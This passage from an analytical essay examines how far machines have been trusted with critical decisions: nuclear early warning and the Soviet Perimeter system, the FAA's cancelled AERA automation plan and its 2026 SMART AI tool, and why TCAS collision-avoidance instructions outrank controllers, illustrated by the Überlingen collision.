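Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied the American alarms, argues that the same faults could have had worse results during a crisis, or if Soviet missile tests had happened at the same moment, according to the National Security Archive's summary. Podvig notes that in 1980 the people involved had sensor data showing that there was no attack, yet they still gave weight to a screen of random numbers and escalated after NORAD had called the data false. He concludes that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything", because people follow checklists written by people who assumed that an attack could come at any minute.

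On the evidence, these alarms were several steps away from a launch, though those steps would have been less reliable in a crisis. The American alarms are better evidence for the value of independent sensors than for that of human judgement, because a computer programmed to compare NORAD's display with satellite and radar data could also have rejected the warnings, and faster. Petrov is a better example of human judgement. He doubted the warning because of his beliefs about how wars start, which nobody had programmed into the computer.

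The checks also took time. Six minutes was affordable against missiles fired from Soviet territory, but too long for the Pentagon's worst submarine case.

### Perimeter

Waiting for explosions protected the Soviet Union from acting on a false warning, but it created a different danger. The first explosions might kill everyone with the authority to retaliate. Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, was the Soviet answer. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, and the National Security Archive describe it in similar terms:

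1. Someone switches the system on.
2. Sensors that measure radiation, ground tremors and air pressure look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If they find one, the system checks whether it still has a link to the leadership.
4. If the link is dead, the system treats the leaders as dead too and transfers launch authority to a small duty crew in a protected bunker.
5. The crew can launch command rockets, which transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

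Perimeter therefore still relied on people to fire, although machines gathered the information, drew the conclusion and determined who held authority. It is unclear how much choice the crew really had, since officers who had just learned that their country was under nuclear attack and their leaders were gone would have had little reason to refuse. Bruce Blair, the former American launch officer, was uneasy that the system gave launch orders to so few people "with so much automation".

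According to the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, Soviet designers also considered a version of Perimeter with no crew, but the leadership turned it down. This would be the clearest case of a government rejecting automatic launch after seriously weighing it. However, the evidence comes mostly from interviews with former Soviet officers and designers after the Cold War. The National Security Archive thinks only declassification by Russia can clarify how Perimeter developed.

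None of the false warnings described above would have triggered Perimeter, because neither a faulty chip nor sunlight on clouds causes ground tremors. An accidental nuclear explosion that also cut communications might have triggered it. The design gave up speed for better evidence, and an automated part of the system made it possible to wait.

### The case for automation today

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin suggested that the United States might need its own "dead hand", based on AI. They argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones leave too little time to detect an attack, decide and respond. An automated response, in their view, would restore the threat of retaliation if an enemy believed that a first strike could paralyse the American command system. Their argument extends the old one about vulnerable missiles to the people who give the orders.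 Schwartz and Horowitz oppose automation and recommend the old alternative of forces that can survive a first strike.

They also identified a motive for automating that is unrelated to speed. A threat to start a nuclear war against a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. Handing the decision to a machine makes the threat more believable because the leader can no longer back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

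To test this, Schwartz and Horowitz asked British respondents to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. Russia explicitly threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one version Putin kept control of the decision, and in the other an AI system would launch as soon as Russian sensors detected NATO's move. Respondents in the first experiment read that a computer "rather than Putin" would have the final say. The later two experiments dropped that phrase, which made the test harder. The 117 members of parliament (MPs) read both versions, while each member of the public read only one.

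| Respondents | Belief that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | Willingness to cross the line | Fear of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12 points higher with automation | Lower: 20% strongly opposed crossing it, against 11% | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant | Higher |
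| 117 MPs, 2024 | No significant difference (0.6 points) | 9 points lower | No significant difference (1.6 points) |

The MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat, even though they did not find it more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their own estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. In the second public experiment, by contrast, automation had a clear effect on how credible people found the threat but an uncertain effect on their willingness to act. These mixed results only partly support the steering-wheel theory.

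The scenario also included confirmation from intelligence agencies that the system was switched on. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that a real government would struggle to prove this and would have a reason to bluff. They describe the effects as "meaningful but modest". They also observe that political leaders are often reluctant to give up personal control over crucial decisions, which may protect against automation better than any argument about false alarms.

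### What governments have promised

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control the decision to use such weapons. That December, Congress included a policy in the annual defence act that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. The clause sets no penalty.

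Britain and France have made similar commitments. Schwartz and Horowitz do not include Russia, which inherited Perimeter, in their list of countries that have done so. In August 2026 they still described the understanding between Washington and Beijing as informal, and they called for a binding treaty among more of the nine nuclear-armed countries, with each country writing the same rule into its own law. They admit that checking compliance might be impossible, since no government will show its launch software to an enemy. A public promise would at least give governments more to lose by cheating.

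The pledges are easiest to keep on the launch decision itself, because no nuclear-armed government is known to want a machine to make it. Several more limited uses of AI do have serious supporters. Some researchers expect AI to make early warning more accurate, which could give leaders more time and fewer false alarms. The agreement between Biden and Xi does not restrict this use. The American review also covers "informing" a decision, but a person who reads an AI system's assessment and passes it on might satisfy that requirement.

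Podvig objects that leaders already base their decisions on information processed by computers, so a rule about the final decision does not address much of the danger. He asks what would have happened in 1980 if the officers had been looking at a sophisticated AI system's assessment instead of a row of numbers. Calling NORAD might not have helped if nobody there understood how the system had reached its conclusion.

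The Soviet Union used computer advice of this kind in its VRYAN program, which estimated the risk of an American first strike from data that officials had selected to fit their existing fears. According to a 1990 review by a US presidential intelligence board, VRYAN's biased estimates contributed to the Soviet war scare of 1983. The program could not launch anything, so a pledge limited to the launch decision would have allowed it.

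Such a pledge would also allow a government to merge all its sensor data into a single AI assessment and remove the separate feeds. Those feeds let officers in Nebraska and at the Pentagon see within a minute that NORAD's display was wrong.

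## Air traffic control: the plan to automate controllers' decisions and its cancellation

American officials argued for decades about how fast a president should decide on a nuclear launch, but few proposed taking the decision away from the president. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, did plan to automate controllers' decisions. It wanted computers to find conflicts between aircraft, choose the solutions and send the instructions to pilots by about 2000. The FAA worked on the plan for more than a decade but never put the most automated version into service.

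### What an en route controller does

En route controllers handle aircraft between airports, mostly at cruising height. Each controller or small team is responsible for a block of airspace called a sector. Their main task is to keep aircraft apart. In most American en route airspace, this means at least five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. They also hand aircraft over to the next sector and issue clearances, which permit an aircraft to fly a particular route and height.

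In the early 1980s, controllers worked from a radar screen and a rack of paper strips, one for each flight. Computers processed the flight plans and labelled the aircraft on the screen. But people made all the control decisions, as Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) pointed out in *Technology and the Future Evolution of the ATC System* (1982).

### The three phases of AERA

The FAA's plan had the name Automated En Route Air Traffic Control, or AERA. It divided the controller's work into four tasks and moved them to the computer in phases:

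| Task | Before AERA | AERA 1 | AERA 2 | AERA 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict each aircraft's path | Controller | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| Find conflicts | Controller, with a late computer alert | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| Choose a solution | Controller | Controller | Computer suggests, controller chooses | Computer |
| Send the clearance | Controller | Controller | Controller | Computer |

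The FAA's *The AERA Concept* (1981) explains how the full system would work. The computer would use each aircraft's planned route, type and weight, along with the winds, to predict its position at each moment. It would compare these predictions over the next 10 to 30 minutes to find pairs of aircraft that would come too close to each other. It would then look for a solution that changed the flights as little as possible, send the new clearance over a digital data link or by synthetic voice, and check that the aircraft followed it.

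The controller would become "the manager of AERA", nominally supervising the system, free to step in at any point and responsible for situations that the software could not handle. *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan* (Nelson, 2024), a memoir by an engineer who worked on AERA at the Mitre research organisation, more bluntly describes the last phase as an end to human sector controllers. The FAA's 1985 schedule had AERA 1 running in 1993, and AERA 2 and AERA 3 by 2000.

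### One conflict under both methods

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two jets are flying at 35,000 feet on tracks that cross at right angles. Each covers eight nautical miles a minute. The eastbound jet is 96 miles from the crossing point and the northbound jet is 100 miles from it. When two aircraft fly at the same speed on tracks at right angles, the closest they come is the difference between those distances divided by the square root of two:

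4 ÷ √2 ≈ 2.8 nautical miles

That is too close, and it will happen in about 12 minutes.

Today, the controller notices that two flights at the same height will reach the same point at almost the same time, or sees a warning from software that compares flight plans. She considers other nearby traffic, perhaps a third aircraft 1,000 feet above, and decides to turn the northbound jet slightly to the right. She gives the instruction by radio or data link, the pilot confirms it, and she checks on the screen that the jet turns. If she misses the conflict, a separate alert goes off when the aircraft get closer. Nelson recalls that controllers nicknamed an early version of this alert the "snitch patch".

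Under AERA 3, the computer finds the same conflict and tests possible solutions against all the other traffic in several sectors. It might slow the northbound jet by about 3 percent, so that the jet reaches the crossing 25 seconds later and passes just over five miles from the other one. (A real system would add a margin.) The computer sends the clearance, receives the acknowledgement and monitors the result. The controller may see all this on a display but does not have to approve it.

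Acting early keeps the correction small. With three minutes left, the northbound jet would have to slow by more than 12 percent, so a controller would normally turn it or change its altitude instead.

Twelve minutes is plenty of time for a person to solve this one conflict. AERA's advantage came mainly from the number of conflicts a computer could follow at once, rather than from faster reactions. To keep their workload manageable, controllers relied on standing rules that separated whole streams of traffic. In one FAA example, flights from New York to Washington had to stay at 16,000 to 17,000 feet instead of the preferred 24,000 to 26,000, and burned 7 to 8 percent more fuel as a result. The FAA calculated that without the restriction on one airway in the Northeast, aircraft there would have come into conflict only 1 percent of the time. The airspace had room for them, but controllers could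 not coordinate that many individual clearances.

### The expected savings and the 1981 strike

OTA reported estimates that more direct routes would cut domestic airlines' fuel use by about 3 percent, worth $250 million a year. Automation might also let each controller handle twice as many aircraft. The en route centres cost $375 million a year to operate in 1979, and analysts expected traffic growth to raise that to $600 million. Doubling productivity would save half of that amount. The analysts also expected fewer errors, since controllers' mistakes, such as forgetting or poor coordination, accounted for about 60 percent of the cases in which aircraft came closer together than the rules allowed.

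The FAA's concept document for the project is dated March 1981, months before members of the controllers' union PATCO went on strike that summer and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them. Domogala, in *Back To The Future*, an article for the international federation of controllers' associations, says instead that the government launched the project after the strike, and that success would have let it replace "pesky and disruptive controllers". A colleague at Mitre showed Nelson a report from 1973 that already anticipated AERA 3. Dreyfuss, Boren and colleagues (1973), in *Cost Comparisons of Advanced Air Traffic Management Systems*, a study from the research institute RAND, urged introducing automated control as soon as the technology allowed. They had found that controllers' productivity affected the cost of future systems more than anything else.

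The strike did add a motive for automation. OTA noted that some observers wanted to use the moment to make the system less dependent on any one group of workers. With too few controllers left after the strike, the FAA kept the system running by limiting the number of flights. According to Nelson, this was when traffic flow management, which matches the number of flights to the capacity of airports and airspace, became distinct from the control of individual aircraft.

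### Doubts about the plan

A House appropriations subcommittee asked OTA to review the FAA's modernisation plan, which included AERA. The most serious technical problem OTA's analysts raised in 1982 was computer failure. Controllers using the existing system could go back to manual methods and keep traffic moving, but they might not be able to take over if automation let many more aircraft into the same airspace.

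Their evidence came from experiments in 1971, in which controllers and pilots handled simulated landing approaches with better navigation equipment. The number of aircraft rose by about 25 percent and radio conversation fell by more than half. But at the higher traffic levels, controllers had more trouble dealing with an emergency and restoring normal traffic afterwards, and they asked for more automated help. OTA concluded that there might be a "point of no return", beyond which only another automated system could back up the first. The experiments involved short-takeoff aircraft near an airport rather than AERA, so they support the general worry better than any particular traffic limit.

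The FAA's 1981 design already provided for failures. After a breakdown, the system would automatically thin out traffic until controllers could manage it with whatever equipment still worked. Because aircraft cannot stop and wait, the computers would also continuously prepare backup clearances and store them at neighbouring facilities, ready to send if a centre went down. This was a reasonable answer, but it relied on automation to produce the backup clearances, which partly confirms OTA's point.

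RAND also offered the FAA an alternative to AERA. *Scenarios for evolution of air traffic control* (Wesson, 1981) proposed shared control, in which controllers would keep the main responsibility and computers would assist them with particular tasks. One advantage is that a controller who has been directing the traffic already understands the traffic situation when a tool fails. A supervisor of AERA 3 would have to work it out during the emergency, which is the weakness that Fitts and colleagues had seen in human monitors 30 years earlier.

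Elias (1985), in *Rule-Based Implementation of Automation Aids for ATC Controllers*, reported that the AERA programme had begun as automatic control and, after much scrutiny, had become a looser collection of aids that the FAA could introduce one at a time. Full automation remained the eventual goal for high-altitude airspace.

### Would controllers have accepted it?

Elias, an engineer at MIT, was surprised that working controllers had accepted so few automated aids. He partly blamed old computers and expensive software, but he also thought the aids suited the work badly. Engineers need a problem they can state simply and solve the same way everywhere, but much of a controller's knowledge is local. For instance, a controller may know that a particular flight can take a shortcut on Saturdays because a restricted area is inactive then. An algorithm can also give a correct answer that a controller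 cannot follow, because it does not work through traffic problems the way people do.

Elias observed that this last problem might matter little in a fully automatic system, where nobody has to check each answer, but that it matters a great deal when a controller bears the final responsibility. AERA 2, which would have suggested solutions for people to judge, therefore needed to be easier to understand than AERA 3. He proposed software built from rules that controllers could write themselves, but the technology of 1985 was too slow and limited for practical use.

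The FAA also consulted controllers directly, through a separate team for each phase of AERA. Nelson worked with the AERA 3 team and argued to its members that people should give up minute-by-minute control, which controllers called the "high pucker" part of the job, and supervise the automation instead. He thought automation belonged at the lowest level of the system, where events are most local and fastest, which is close to the argument from speed.

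Nelson thinks he and his colleagues had "some success" in persuading the team, but he was judging his own efforts, and the controllers never had a working AERA 3 to try. His central ideas about how a supervisor would work with the automation never reached the prototype stage.

### The cost-benefit study

AERA needed new computers, which the Advanced Automation System (AAS) would have provided along with new workstations for controllers. The AAS would also have moved the work of about 180 facilities that handle traffic around airports into roughly 23 large centres.

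Between 1984 and 1989, Nelson helped Mitre to compare the costs and benefits of the AAS. The FAA had told Congress that its modernisation plan would reduce the agency's costs, but the analysts found no such saving:

- Maintenance would cost more, because each controller's position would have several large displays and its own processors in place of one main screen and a few simple devices.
- Merging facilities might reduce the number of staff, but controllers' pay depended on how much traffic their facility handled, so each remaining controller would cost more.
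- The new centres would need more communication links to distant radios and radars.

At best, the FAA would roughly break even on staffing and running costs, and it would still have to pay for a large purchase. Airlines and other airspace users stood to gain much more, because AERA would have let them fly closer to their ideal routes. The analysts expected this benefit to outweigh all the costs, even with a generous allowance for overruns.

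The two findings are compatible, because the government would pay and the airlines would gain. But they undermined the promise that had helped win support for the programme. OTA had warned in 1982 that disputes about costs and benefits, rather than technical feasibility, might decide AERA's fate, and this turned out to be a good forecast.

### The end of the Advanced Automation System

According to the General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress, the FAA restructured the AAS in 1994. The agency dropped some parts and scaled back others after the estimated cost had roughly tripled and the expected delays had reached nearly a decade. The auditors blamed changing requirements, weak oversight and software that proved much harder to write than the FAA and its contractor had expected. Nelson writes instead that Congress cancelled the AAS that year, apparently because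 of its rising cost to the budget and despite the benefits to the public. His account is understandable, because Congress controlled the money and applied pressure, but it is too simple.

He also recalls poor risk management more than failed software. In 1987 his team predicted a cost well above the FAA's estimate. He recalls that the agency's figures seven years later were very close to that prediction, and concludes that the overrun should not have surprised anyone.

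Cost and software trouble best explain what happened in 1994. They account for the timing, and for why the FAA dropped parts of the AAS that would not have reduced controllers' authority. They do not explain why the FAA did not return to AERA 3 once it had better computers.

The need for human backup may explain more of that. Domogala writes that the planners had forgotten about contingencies, and presents Nelson as saying that "there was a need" to keep large facilities as backups staffed by controllers. Nelson's memoir says only that he favoured this option. Still, a manual backup requires enough controllers with recent practice to take over, and most of the labour saving from AERA 3 depended on employing fewer controllers. An agency that pays for both the automation and the backup loses much of the saving.

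There is less evidence that controllers' resistance stopped the plan. The government had dismissed most of the strikers, and the controllers the FAA consulted seem to have been open to persuasion. Elias's account suggests that resistance may have slowed the adoption of individual aids.

It is also hard to tell whether unresolved questions about responsibility influenced the 1994 decision. Nelson and Domogala both regard responsibility as a central problem, but they were writing decades later. AERA 3 would have made the problem acute, since a supervisor could have been held responsible for a clearance she had neither chosen nor seen. Its designers also relied on collision-avoidance equipment aboard the aircraft, which would have spread responsibility further.

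The FAA gave up an expensive computer system, and the plan for AERA 3 ended with it. The cancellation is therefore weak evidence that anyone rejected fully automated control on principle. The decades since are better evidence, because controllers still made the decisions even as computers improved enormously.

### What survived, and the advice of 1998

When Nelson retired from the FAA in 2011, the only AERA function he knew to be in use was a version of the flight plan probe, which predicts conflicts and leaves the controller to resolve them. The FAA was still replacing the main en route computers, nearly two decades behind the original schedule.

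In 1998 the National Research Council panel on air traffic control gave reasons for stopping at roughly this point. It favoured human-centred automation, which starts from what controllers need to do the job well. The probe fits the panel's preference for automating information rather than risky decisions. AERA 2 could also have followed the panel's advice, since it would only have suggested solutions. AERA 3 would have chosen and sent clearances itself, which would have gone beyond that advice unless its designers could show that controllers would still be able to take over.

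The panel reported four years after the AAS collapsed, so its advice cannot have caused the cancellation. But it gave a reason for leaving decisions with controllers, who had kept them only because of budget problems. That reason depends less on the state of technology than the Fitts list did, because a more accurate computer does not by itself maintain the skills of the person supervising it.

### The FAA's AI planning tool

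In June 2026 the FAA awarded Air Space Intelligence a 12-year, $875 million contract covering a new data system for the FAA's national command centre and an AI tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories). According to BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026), the FAA began using SMART in the Washington area on 21 September, extended it to centres in Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami, and announced on 10 November that it would use the tool in the airspace of all 22 en route centres.

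SMART is a tool for traffic flow management, the job that grew out of the 1981 strike. It combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict where too many aircraft will need the same airspace or runway. It then recommends changes to routes, schedules and arrival order. Much of this happens before take-off. Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026) quotes the agency's aim of "strategically coordinating schedules and trajectories before aircraft depart", and Flying magazine reported that the tool would make some predictions months in advance.

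A team of FAA specialists in Washington checks the recommendations before passing them to local facilities, where controllers decide whether to accept them. SMART does not send clearances or choose how to separate two converging aircraft. In the example of the two jets, an hour earlier it might have recommended moving one flight to a less crowded route. If the jets still came into conflict, the controller would handle it as before.

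Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy answered "hell no" when asked whether AI would replace controllers and manage the airspace, Travel Tomorrow reported. FAA's *SMART One Pager* states that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely separated. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford argues that the tool fills a gap because no FAA facility has a single view of the whole national airspace, according to OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026).

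Most of the critics' worries concern how the FAA tested and introduced the tool. The controllers' union says that the agency did not consult it on design, testing or implementation. If so, controllers had less say over an advisory tool in 2026 than they had over AERA 3, which threatened their jobs far more directly. *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool* (Ryan, 2026) describes a congressional letter that raised concerns about safety testing, controller training and oversight. Twenty-five lawmakers asked for a pause, but the FAA went ahead with the national expansion. House Democrats have since asked the Government Accountability Office, which audited the AAS under an earlier name, to review the rollout. One sceptic, Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, said that a conversation with Bedford had eased some of his worries, according to *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic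 control tool* (Graham, 2026).

Air Space Intelligence's technology already helps airline dispatchers, who plan flights for a single company, but OPB reports that sceptics question whether it can do the same for the whole country. Critics also told NPR that the tool would not solve the larger problems of air traffic control (Rose, 2026, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*). The chief executives of Delta and American Airlines support it, although airlines had warned that an abrupt change could cause needless cancellations.

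The published results are limited. According to the FAA, SMART helped reroute 180 flights after its launch, saving each about 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. Over the seven weeks to 10 November, that is fewer than four of the more than 45,000 flights the system handles each day. The figures don't show whether the tool affects safety or how it performs when it advises on thousands of flights at once.

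OTA's old question about backup also remains open, even if controllers keep the final say as promised. The FAA lists making the most of existing airspace capacity as one of SMART's benefits. If the agency scheduled more aircraft through a sector than controllers could manage without the tool's forecasts, a failure could leave them with too much traffic, even though the software had never instructed a pilot. The FAA would then need a way to reduce traffic quickly, as AERA's designers had proposed in 1981.

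## Aircraft collision avoidance: why the machine's instruction outranks the controller's

Controllers kept the job of separating aircraft after the FAA gave up AERA, but they lose it in the last half minute before a possible collision. By then an airliner's onboard computer, part of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), may have issued an instruction to climb or descend. The pilots must follow it even if a controller has just told them to do the opposite.

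The pressure to build collision avoidance systems came from accidents, whereas the wish to save labour had helped to drive AERA. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, traces the idea to 1956, when the American scientist John Morrel proposed basing collision warnings on time instead of distance. A month later, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. Manufacturers had working prototypes by the early 1970s, but in busy airspace these would have raised so many needless alarms that crews would have stopped trusting them. The FAA started developing TCAS after a collision over San Diego killed 144 people in 1978. After a collision at Cerritos, California, killed 82 in 1986, Congress made TCAS compulsory for some categories of aircraft. The American requirement began to apply at the end of 1993, and Europe's followed in 2000.

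### How TCAS decides when to act

TCAS sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their height. It works out the distance from how long the reply takes, and then estimates the time left:

time to closest approach ≈ distance ÷ closing speed

The collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002 provides real numbers. According to the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, the two aircraft were 7.11 nautical miles apart when TCAS told their crews to manoeuvre. They were closing at between 702 and 718 knots. Taking 710 knots:

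7.11 ÷ 710 × 3,600 ≈ 36 seconds

Above 20,000 feet, TCAS issues a traffic advisory about 48 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, telling the crew to look out for the other aircraft. At about 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, which tells them how to avoid it. Issuing advisories at a fixed distance would work much less well, because the time left depends on how fast the aircraft are closing. At 7.11 miles, two aircraft closing at 300 knots have 85 seconds left, while two closing at 1,200 knots, the maximum TCAS is designed for according to the Flight Safety Foundation, have only 21.

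The formula fails when aircraft drift together slowly, because the estimated time stays long even when they are very close. TCAS therefore also reacts to distance alone, with a threshold between 0.2 and 1.1 miles depending on height. It makes a similar vertical check and issues a resolution advisory only if the aircraft fail both. The advised manoeuvre should leave at least 300 to 700 feet between them, according to FAA slides.

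If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate over a data link, telling one crew to climb and the other to descend. The instructions avoid making the flight paths cross where possible. At Überlingen the aircraft were only about 50 feet apart in height, and TCAS instructed the lower one to descend.

TCAS is designed for a pilot who responds within five seconds and then climbs or descends at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. With 36 seconds left, that moves the aircraft roughly 750 feet, so it is usually enough for one pilot to obey, provided the other doesn't manoeuvre in the same direction.

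### The night at Zurich

The aircraft were a Tupolev carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots, flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet on a clear, moonless night, and their tracks crossed at right angles. The Swiss control centre in Zurich was responsible for that part of German airspace.

Two controllers were on the night shift. One went to rest at about 21:15 (all times are UTC, two hours behind local time), an unofficial practice that managers had tolerated for years, and left the other to handle all of the centre's airspace alone. Technicians were reorganising the system that night and had switched the radar to a fallback mode, which removed the visual conflict alert. The controller did not know that the alert was missing. It would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision.

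The technicians had also switched off the main telephone lines, and the backup was faulty. When a delayed Airbus needed to land at Friedrichshafen, the controller tried seven times to phone the airport. He was working two radio frequencies at two screens, moving between the screens on his chair. At 21:33:24 an alert went off at the neighbouring centre in Karlsruhe. Controllers there tried eleven times to phone Zurich but could not get through. The rules did not let them instruct the aircraft without coordinating with Zurich first.

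To keep the required separation, the controller had to order the Tupolev down by 21:33:49. He noticed the conflict a minute later.

| Time | Seconds left | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 | TCAS issues a traffic advisory in both cockpits. |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet. The message takes almost eight seconds. |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | The Tupolev starts down. At the same moment TCAS tells its crew to climb and the Boeing's to descend. |
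| 21:34:58 | 34 | The Boeing's captain switches off the autopilot and begins to descend. |
| 21:34:59 | 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS says "climb". The instructor in command answers that the controller is guiding them down. |
| 21:35:00 | 32 | An audible conflict alert goes off in Zurich, but nobody hears it. |
| 21:35:03 | 29 | The controller repeats his instruction. He then tells the crew that the other aircraft is on their right. It is on their left. |
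| 21:35:10 | 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster. |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent". The controller, now dealing with the Airbus, misses it. |
| 21:35:24 | 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster. The copilot repeats this, but the descent continues. |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. All 71 people die. |

Either the controller's instruction or the TCAS advisories alone would have prevented the collision. Both aircraft had descended about 1,100 feet when they collided, so if one had stayed level, the other would have passed well below it. The BFU concluded that the controller's order, though late, would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. A EUROCONTROL simulation showed that the TCAS advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them.

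TCAS also had a weakness in that it could reverse its instructions during an encounter only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. These two descended at almost the same altitude, so the Tupolev's instruction remained to climb and the Boeing's to descend. Engineers had already developed a change to this logic before the accident. EUROCONTROL calculated that the modified system would have reversed the instructions in time to avoid the collision if the Boeing's crew had then obeyed. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) describes a revised proposal from 2004, which its engineers helped to test in simulations. Europe did not require a version with better reversal logic until December 2015.

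### The earlier warning and the new rule

Almost the same conflict between a controller's instruction and TCAS had occurred in Japan in January 2001, seventeen months before Überlingen. A controller who meant to tell one Japan Airlines jet to descend gave the instruction to another by mistake. The TCAS instruction to that crew was to climb, but the captain kept descending, while the crew of the other jet followed their own TCAS instruction to descend. The jets narrowly missed each other, and about 100 people were injured in the violent last-second manoeuvre.

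The international rules in 2002 did not settle whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller when their instructions conflicted. The procedures for pilots from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, described TCAS as assistance and left pilots "full authority" to choose how to resolve a conflict. Another ICAO document warned against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS advisory, but it was mainly a technical specification for equipment. The Tupolev's flight manual contained the same contradiction, treating air traffic control as the main protection against collisions but prohibiting manoeuvres contrary to TCAS. The crew had taken a TCAS course but had never practised using it in a simulator.

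In 1998 Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities had advised pilots to follow TCAS if it conflicted with a controller, but this guidance did not bind either of the airlines involved. Three months after the collision, the BFU asked ICAO to make pilots follow resolution advisories whatever a controller said before, during or after them. ICAO's procedures now require this unless obeying would endanger the aircraft, and even then pilots must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

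### Why the machine comes first

A rule that always put the controller first would also have prevented the Überlingen collision, if both crews had known about his instruction and followed it. The case for putting TCAS first depends on what information the controller and TCAS each have, and what each can do, in half a minute.

Zurich's radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, the controller's message took eight seconds, and pilots need up to five seconds to respond. In the worst case, these delays take up 25 of the 35 seconds after a resolution advisory, leaving the controller ten seconds to understand the conflict and choose a solution. TCAS recalculates every second and coordinates with the other aircraft, but the controller usually learns about an advisory only when a pilot reports it. The Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report theirs, partly because the copilot had been on his way to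 the lavatory and the controller was using the frequency.

The BFU also doubted that pilots could do better by looking out of the window. The Tupolev's crew saw the Boeing's lights almost a minute before impact, but at night, without other visual references, they could not reliably judge its height or path.

Most of the argument for automating because of speed holds in this narrow case. Seconds decide whether aircraft collide, people react more slowly than the machine, and the machine's instruction is usually good enough. EUROCONTROL's simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 20. That figure comes from models rather than real traffic and covers only the system's logic.

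TCAS can still fail, and in rare cases it could cause a collision that would not otherwise have happened. It cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off. Over Brazil in 2006, this left a Boeing 737 with no warning of a business jet flying towards it, and 154 people died. TCAS also sometimes orders unnecessary manoeuvres, for example when aircraft approach parallel runways. EUROCONTROL still tells pilots not to judge at the time whether an advisory is necessary, because only later analysis can show that reliably. A pilot who does so may undo the coordination with the other aircraft.

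### Do pilots obey?

EUROCONTROL calls pilots' response the most important factor in how well TCAS performs. The agency measures compliance by checking what the aircraft is doing 8 or 12 seconds after an advisory. In 2025 it published a guide to an online tool for checking this.

Monitoring has found that pilots sometimes misunderstand the system's instructions as well as disobey them. *TCAS II version 7.1*, an article on the aviation safety website SKYbrary, reports many cases in which pilots heard "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" and climbed or descended faster, when the instruction meant they should do so more slowly. The designers replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off", which sometimes requires a bigger change in vertical speed than necessary but is much harder to misunderstand.

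Pilots also get little practice with real advisories. In one European simulation, TCAS issued 1,624 resolution advisories in 12 million flight hours, or about one every 7,400 hours. The Boeing's captain had flown 851 hours in the year before the accident. Flying that much each year, he would have received one roughly every nine years.

Airbus offers an autopilot mode that flies the manoeuvre itself. The pilots watch and can disconnect it, which moves them from in the loop to on the loop. This removes the delay while a pilot reacts and the chance that a pilot mistakenly descends when instructed to climb. But even in a conventional cockpit, TCAS already made most of the decision. In Parasuraman and colleagues' terms, it gathers the information, analyses it and selects the action, leaving the pilot only to carry it out. On Sheridan's scale that looks like level 4, a single suggestion, but the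 rule makes the suggestion binding. Regulation gave TCAS its authority, so the equipment did not have to prevent pilots from overriding it.

A successor, ACAS X, is coming into use. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) discusses it as one of the solutions that regulators have accepted. Engineers wrote TCAS's rules by hand. For ACAS X, they used a computer to work out the best advisories in advance, weighing the risk of collision against needless alerts. European tests of the version for large aircraft found a 16 to 24 percent safety improvement when pilots followed their advisories, and about 47 percent when one of them did not. It also issued about 60 percent fewer resolution advisories, but did slightly worse than TCAS in some encounters between 5,000 and 13,500 feet. Europe approved it for use in March 2025.

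### What controllers gave up

The handover was easier to accept than AERA because it was limited. TCAS only tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. Every manufacturer uses the same certified logic, so regulators can test it against huge numbers of simulated encounters. The pilot still flies the aircraft and can refuse an instruction that would endanger it.

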